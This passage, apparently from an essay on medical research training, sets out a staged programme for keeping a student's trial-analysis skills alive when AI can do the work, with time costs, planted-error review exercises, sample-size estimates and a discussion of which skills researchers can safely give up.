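| Three analyses without AI | 36 hours | 6 hours | Partly tested |
| Two analyses with AI as explainer and critic | 20 hours | 3 hours | Partly tested |
| Four AI analyses, each after writing down her own view | 8 hours | 2 hours | Partly tested |
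| Twelve AI analyses, six with planted errors | 12 hours | 10 hours | Untested as training |
| Unaided test six weeks later | 3 hours | 1 hour | Tested as a way to measure skill |
| One unaided analysis every three months | 48 hours a year | 4 hours a year | Untested |

In the opening test, she gets the protocol and data from a finished trial and has to analyse the data in a room without AI. Two people mark 20 of her decisions, such as which patients she included and which time point she used, and she gets nine right.

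She then analyses three small trials by herself. In one of them, joining two tables drops 38 of the 200 patients, and she notices only because her totals don't match the protocol. It takes her an afternoon to trace the problem. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people learn to debug by working through errors like this themselves. Bastani and colleagues' pupils also did better in the exam when they had practised without an unrestricted chatbot. Both studies used much shorter tasks than hers.

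For the next two trials, the student may ask a model what different methods assume and have it criticise her finished analysis, but it may not write the analysis. The results of Contractor and Reyes and of Kumar et al. support this step. Her supervisor can set it up easily, because the version that gave hints to pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study was the same model with added instructions and safeguards, though the student can still open another chatbot.

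Next, she works with complete AI analyses. Before opening each one, she writes down which patients should count, which method she would use and roughly what result she expects. She then goes through every disagreement between her answers and the AI's. Judging first gave physicians only limited protection against an LLM's errors, so her supervisor adds a rule that she may change her mind only for a reason she can find in the protocol or the data. Nobody has tested that rule either, though it sounds sensible.

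In the next step, she reviews 12 analyses that look equally polished. Six are sound, and the other six each contain one planted error, such as a standard error in place of a standard deviation, a result from week 8 when the protocol specified week 12, or a missing outcome that the protocol had promised. She finds three of the six errors and also wrongly changes two of the sound analyses. Twelve analyses are far too few to measure her ability, since finding three of six errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The exercise is meant to prepare for a discussion afterwards, in which she has to explain what she could have checked to find the other three errors and why she changed two analyses that were right.

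Six weeks later, she analyses a new trial without AI and gets 15 decisions right. In Fan's notation, K₀ is 9, K₁ is 15 and ΔK is 6. Her supervisor can't tell how much of the gain came from the programme, because she would have learned something in any case and the second trial may have been easier. If he has several students, he can control for the difference in difficulty by giving half of them the two trials in the opposite order.

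A test of the programme would have to randomise students to it or to ordinary supervision. About 30 students per group would be enough if the effect were as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but an effect half that size would require about 115 per group. Few departments train that many people to analyse trials, so several universities would have to cooperate.

Up to the second test, the programme takes 82 hours of the student's time, or about two working weeks, and 23 hours of the supervisor's. Some of the student's hours aren't extra, because the student would have analysed some trials anyway. The ten hours the supervisor spends planting errors may be harder to find, though other groups could reuse the material. A group with time for only part of the programme should probably keep the unaided analyses, which have the best evidence behind them, and the two tests, which take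 little time.

### Which skills can people give up?

The quarterly analyses are the easiest part to object to. They take more than a working week every year, for as long as she remains in research, to preserve skills she may never need. Oettl and colleagues make the general argument by comparing AI to calculators, which in their view freed mathematicians to concentrate on harder problems. They expect AI to move physicians towards more demanding work similarly, and consider deskilling a serious concern only once a machine can do a task completely. They make an exception for trainees, for whom they think never-skilling is the greater long-term danger.

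Comparing AI to a calculator is fair for some skills. Hardly anyone needs to calculate a standard deviation by hand, and a researcher who forgets the commands for drawing a graph can look them up. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz for much the same reason. But a calculator gives the right answer nearly every time, and its user still decides what to calculate. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, in which students handed over creating and analysing far more often than simpler kinds of thinking.

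In many cases, a group could test whether it still needs a skill by planting an error that someone with the skill would notice and seeing whether anything else catches it. If the student has forgotten how to join two tables but an automatic patient count flags the missing 38, she can safely do without that skill. If the analysis uses the wrong time point and only someone who has read the protocol and knows why week 12 matters would notice, somebody in the group has to keep that skill. One person is enough, as long as that person actually checks the analyses.
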